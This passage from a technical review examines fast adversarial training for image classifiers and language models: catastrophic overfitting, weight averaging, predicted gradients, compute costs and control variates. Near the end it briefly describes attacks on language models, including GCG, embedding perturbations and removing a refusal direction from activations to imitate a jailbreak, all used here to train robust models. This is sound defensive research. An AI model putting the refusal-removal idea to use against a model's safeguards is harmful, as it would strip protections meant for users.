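| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |

Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint that does best against PGD on a validation set, usually one from before the collapse, so plain FGSM scores above zero here. The random-start result has a standard deviation of 5.33 points over three runs, so it depends partly on luck. NuAT, which penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed images, came within half a point of PGD training and took 42% as long. GradAlign took nearly three times as long as N-FGSM and was no more robust.

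Two further remedies need little extra computation. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) starts each attack from earlier perturbations instead of random noise, and reached 49.89% accuracy under AutoAttack in this benchmark. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the shape of the step according to how the gradient's size is spread over its coordinates. Training takes 2% longer than with FGSM, and in the paper's tests it did not collapse at ε = 8/255, even without noise. The paper's best result, 49.62% under AutoAttack, used a noisy start.

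Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches of plain FGSM training to examine the collapse. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to zero. A running average of the weights, which moves 0.05% of the way towards the current weights at each update, kept its robustness throughout. Along the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, so minimising it does little to move the weights back.

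Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops too far. The underlying method, which is related to NuAT, collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none with it. It reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. The reset failed on plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too. These are one researcher's results on small images and still need independent confirmation.

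Teymourian and colleagues adjust the size of the step instead. Let g be the gradient before the step, p its signs and g′ the gradient after the step. They set the next step size to

α = α₀ / (1 − r), where r = (p · g′) / (sum of the |gᵢ|)

up to a maximum of 2ε. The ratio r is the share of the original slope that remains after the step. With their α₀ of 0.02, an r of 0.5 gives a step of 0.04. At ε = 8/255, any r above about 0.68 gives the maximum, which is 0.063. Because g′ comes from the backward pass that updates the weights, it requires almost no extra work. They apply a moving average of r from earlier batches and choose each coordinate's step at random between zero and α.

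On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, training with this method gave 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. N-FGSM's noise works well on CIFAR-10 but evidently not on every dataset. Teymourian and colleagues attribute the collapse to perturbations that vary too little in size and direction. However, when they removed the random variation from their method, accuracy under PGD hardly changed (45.56% with it and 45.35% without). Removing the calculated step size cut accuracy to 17.23%. Getting the perturbation size right appears to matter more than varying it, which fits the 2020 argument about the quality of the approximation.

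### At most about twice as fast

A predicted gradient reduces the computation needed for the attack but not for the weight update. Again taking one forward pass as the unit, the update takes three units. An exact FGSM example adds two units, or three if the software also computes weight gradients during the attack. A prediction from a hidden state a quarter of the way through the network adds 0.25 units.

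| Training step | Attack | Update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Free | About 0 | 3 | About 3 |
| Predicted FGSM | 0.25 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Exact FGSM | 2 or 3 | 3 | 5 or 6 |
| Predicted PGD, 10 steps | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Exact PGD, 10 steps | 20 or 30 | 3 | 23 or 33 |

Replacing exact FGSM with predicted FGSM therefore makes training 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast (5/3.25 to 6/3.25), not counting the time for any fitting. The attack ran about twelve times as fast on Qwen2.5-3B, but even an attack that took no time would make training only 1.7 to 2 times as fast.

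Wong and colleagues' timings roughly match these counts. One epoch took 13.1 seconds with the free method, 25.4 with FGSM and 104.9 with seven-step PGD, a ratio of about 1 to 2 to 8. This ratio fits six units for FGSM better than five, so their attack may have computed weight gradients it didn't need. If predicted gradients had worked equally well in their fastest run, the run would have taken about 3.4 minutes instead of 6.3, again without counting the fit.

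The free method takes slightly less computation per update than predicted FGSM would, and its gradients are exact apart from being one update old. Predicted gradients would therefore be faster overall only if they needed fewer updates. That is possible, since the free method took 80 epochs to reach 45% accuracy under PGD, while FGSM took 15.

Ten predicted steps would take about as much compute as one exact step, but the exact step succeeded more often on HarmBench. This result gives no reason to prefer predicted PGD for training, though it doesn't prove that exact FGSM would also be better there.

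### Refitting as the weights change

A tester can use one predictor for as long as the model stays the same, but training changes the model at every update. A fitted predictor has to be used on 1,280 to 2,113 examples before it saves any time, according to Ciosek and colleagues' break-even figures for Qwen2.5-3B. At a batch size of 64, that is 20 to 33 updates. Keeping 90% of the possible saving requires using the same fitted predictor for ten times as long, or 200 to 330 updates.

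Nobody has measured how quickly a linear predictor goes out of date during adversarial training. Ciosek and colleagues measured something similar in their earlier paper on training language models. Their low-precision predictor works from an old copy of the weights, and they recorded how much of the variation in weight gradients between examples the predictor still explained as the copy aged.

| Age of the weights, in updates | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 100 |
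|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal learning rate | 98.8% | 88.3% | 79.4% | 70.4% | 48.4% |
| Fine-tuning learning rate | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 96.9% |

If a linear predictor went out of date in the same way, at a normal learning rate it would lose much of its accuracy before it had saved as much computation as it took to fit. At the low learning rate used for fine-tuning, it could easily last long enough. A predictor may lose accuracy faster in adversarial training than we would expect from these figures, because adversarial training is meant to change how the loss responds to the input. In Pan's experiments, the training attack's direction lost most of its agreement with PGD within 200 to 300 batches before a collapse. A trainer who refits the predictor every 300 updates could miss the whole decline.

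Refitting might take much less time inside a training run, though. Ciosek and colleagues fitted one of their predictors on 1,050 exact gradients, from 50 prompts and 20 extra attack steps on each. The fit took 159 seconds, or 0.15 seconds per gradient, which is about as long as an exact FGSM example takes. Nearly all the fitting time therefore goes into computing gradients, and adversarial training could supply those with almost no extra computation. As in the free method, the backward pass for each update can continue to the input, and the forward pass has already produced the hidden states.

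Solving the regression again would also be manageable. At the width of Llama-2-7B, a standard method takes roughly 0.2 trillion operations, compared with 1.4 trillion for one forward pass on a 100-token prompt. A trainer could therefore update the predictor every few batches and give older data less weight, though Ciosek and colleagues don't test this.

*Fast AdvProp* (2022) describes a training run in which the loss stopped being a valid number when recycled gradients were combined with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over many images. The attack used long-run averages while training used those of the current batch, and the paper suggests that this mismatch caused the failure.

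### Robust only to predicted perturbations

Even if refitting the predictor takes little compute, the model might learn to resist predicted perturbations without becoming robust to others. Suppose a classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and chooses the correct class when the score is positive. The predictor, fitted when w₂ was negative, always lowers x₁ by 0.2 and raises x₂ by 0.2. Training then changes both weights to 5. The predicted perturbation now changes the score by −1 + 1 = 0, so the model appears perfectly robust during training, but exact FGSM would lower both inputs by 0.2 and reduce the score by 2.

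Refitting the predictor would fix this case, because the exact gradient is still informative. It wouldn't fix gradient masking, because the predictor would learn from the masked gradients. Predicted gradients could therefore add a new way for training to fail without preventing catastrophic overfitting.

The predictor's errors might also help, by making it harder for the model to overfit to one exact perturbation. On Qwen2.5-3B, Ciosek and colleagues measured sign agreement between 59% and 65% and cosines between 0.33 and 0.43. To first order, a predicted step would have perhaps a fifth to two-fifths of the effect of an exact one, and the rest of the perturbation would act somewhat like noise. N-FGSM adds noise on purpose, and Wong and colleagues concluded that training doesn't need a strong attack.

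However, a linear map produces the same error whenever it receives the same hidden state, whereas N-FGSM draws new noise for each example. If the predictor returns nearly the same direction for all inputs, the model can learn to ignore that direction. A predicted FGSM step is also as long as an exact one, so it lacks the shorter perturbation that a random start gives. Neither the risk nor the possible benefit has been tested for predicted gradients.

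One experiment could separate the effect of the predictor's lower accuracy from the effect of the regular pattern in its mistakes. It would compare a model trained with predicted signs to one trained with exact signs, after flipping enough of the exact signs at random to match the predictor's rate of agreement with the true gradient. If only the second model becomes robust, the pattern of mistakes probably explains the difference. If both do, the loss of accuracy matters little for training.

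A trainer could also monitor for problems during the run. Teymourian and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between the gradient used for the attack and the one from the weight update. It started to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. With a predictor, the trainer could compare the predicted and exact gradients at each perturbed input before adding the exact one to the predictor's fit. This would measure sign agreement on every batch with almost no extra computation.

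High agreement would not rule out masking, so the trainer would still need to run an occasional PGD test. For CIFAR-10, ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images takes about as much computation as 20,000 forward passes. An epoch of predicted FGSM on the other 49,000 images takes about as much as 159,000, so testing after every epoch would add 13% to the computation. Abnormal examples would be a poor warning sign, because a bad gradient prediction can lower the loss even when the model is behaving normally.

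### Learned attackers and activation directions

The closest experiments on images use a trained network to produce part of the attack. In *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), Jiang and colleagues train an attack network alongside the classifier, and their stronger versions give it the classifier's gradient as an input. In *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021), Jia and colleagues train a generator to choose the starting point for FGSM from the image and its gradient. Both papers report better robustness than comparable standard methods. They show that a learned attacker can adapt as the classifier changes, but it still receives exact gradients, so training still requires the backward pass that computes them.

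In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) perturb a language model's embeddings during fine-tuning. The resulting models also resist attacks that change the text, including GCG, so embedding perturbations can evidently be useful in training even when no user could submit them as text. This matters for predicted gradients, which have worked fastest on embeddings. However, the paper's attack uses exact gradients, so it doesn't show whether predicted ones would be accurate enough.

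Yu and colleagues (2024) avoid the gradient search in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They subtract the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones, which gives a direction associated with refusing. During fine-tuning, they remove this direction from the activations to imitate a successful attack, and train the model to refuse anyway. They report better resistance to several kinds of attack with much less computation than gradient-based training.

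The last of these four methods is the most encouraging for gradient prediction, because it replaces the search with a direction found with only forward passes. But if using one direction for all harmful requests gives enough protection, a trainer may not need a predictor that adapts to each prompt. The method also changes activations inside the network rather than input embeddings, and it depends on refusal having such a direction, so it has no obvious counterpart for ordinary image classification.

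### Correcting predictions with a control variate

Predicted gradients also bias the weight updates if a trainer uses them there directly. In a run of 10,000 updates in the earlier paper by Ciosek and colleagues, this kept the loss 0.04 to 0.10 above that of exact training throughout. They remove the bias with a control variate, a standard statistical method that combines a few exact values with many approximate ones:

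estimate = ḡ_C + β · (h̄_P − h̄_C)

Here ḡ_C is the average exact gradient over a small batch C, h̄_C is the average predicted gradient over the same batch, and h̄_P is the average predicted gradient over a larger, separate batch P. The coefficient β sets the weight of the correction.

For example, suppose that one coordinate of the exact gradient averages 1.8 on the small batch, and the predictor gives 2.3 there and 2.6 on the large batch. With β = 1, the estimate is 1.8 + (2.6 − 2.3) = 2.1. If the predictor is always 0.5 too high, that error appears in both predicted averages and cancels out. The estimate is right on average for any predictor and any β fixed in advance, and a bad predictor only makes it noisier. With the best β, the variance is

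(variance with the small batch alone) · [1 − ρ² · m_P / (m_P + m_C)]

where ρ is the correlation between exact and predicted gradients, and m_C and m_P are the batch sizes. With 16 exact examples, 332 predicted ones and ρ² = 0.98, the small batch becomes worth about sixteen times its size.

The practical gain was smaller. Ciosek and colleagues' predictor needs as much computation per example as 7.4 forward passes, which is more than an exact gradient needs, so the method only makes sense if spare processors can run it with very few resources. The researchers simulated such processors on ordinary hardware, and the advantage largely disappeared once a forward pass on them took as much as a tenth of the normal resources. In the 10,000-update run, corrected training was ahead of exact training at first, but its loss began to rise after about 3,400 updates as the predictions got worse.

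This correction doesn't work for the attack, because FGSM needs a separate input gradient for every example, while a weight update needs only the average gradient over a batch. Correcting an example's predicted gradient with the exact one would require the backward pass that the predictor was supposed to replace.

Taking the sign causes a second problem, because an unbiased gradient estimate can have the wrong sign most of the time. Suppose one coordinate of the gradient is exactly 0.1, and its estimate is −0.3 with probability 0.6 and 0.7 with probability 0.4. The estimate averages −0.18 + 0.28 = 0.1, but its sign is wrong 60% of the time. FGSM discards the size of the estimate, so the rarer, larger positive values can't offset the more frequent negative ones.

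A control variate could still correct the weight update that follows the attack. The trainer would attack a small batch with both exact PGD and predicted FGSM, and a large batch with predicted FGSM only. In the formula, g would be the weight gradient on the PGD examples and h the weight gradient on the predicted-FGSM ones. On average, the result would equal the update from training on PGD examples alone, even if the predicted attack were poor.

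With the same batch sizes and ten-step PGD, one update would take about 1,500 units of compute, enough for ordinary PGD training on 65 examples. The corrected batch of 16 is worth more than 65 ordinary examples only if ρ² is above about 0.79. It's unclear whether a predicted attack with 60% of its signs right would produce weight gradients that similar to PGD's, and Ciosek and colleagues don't test this use.
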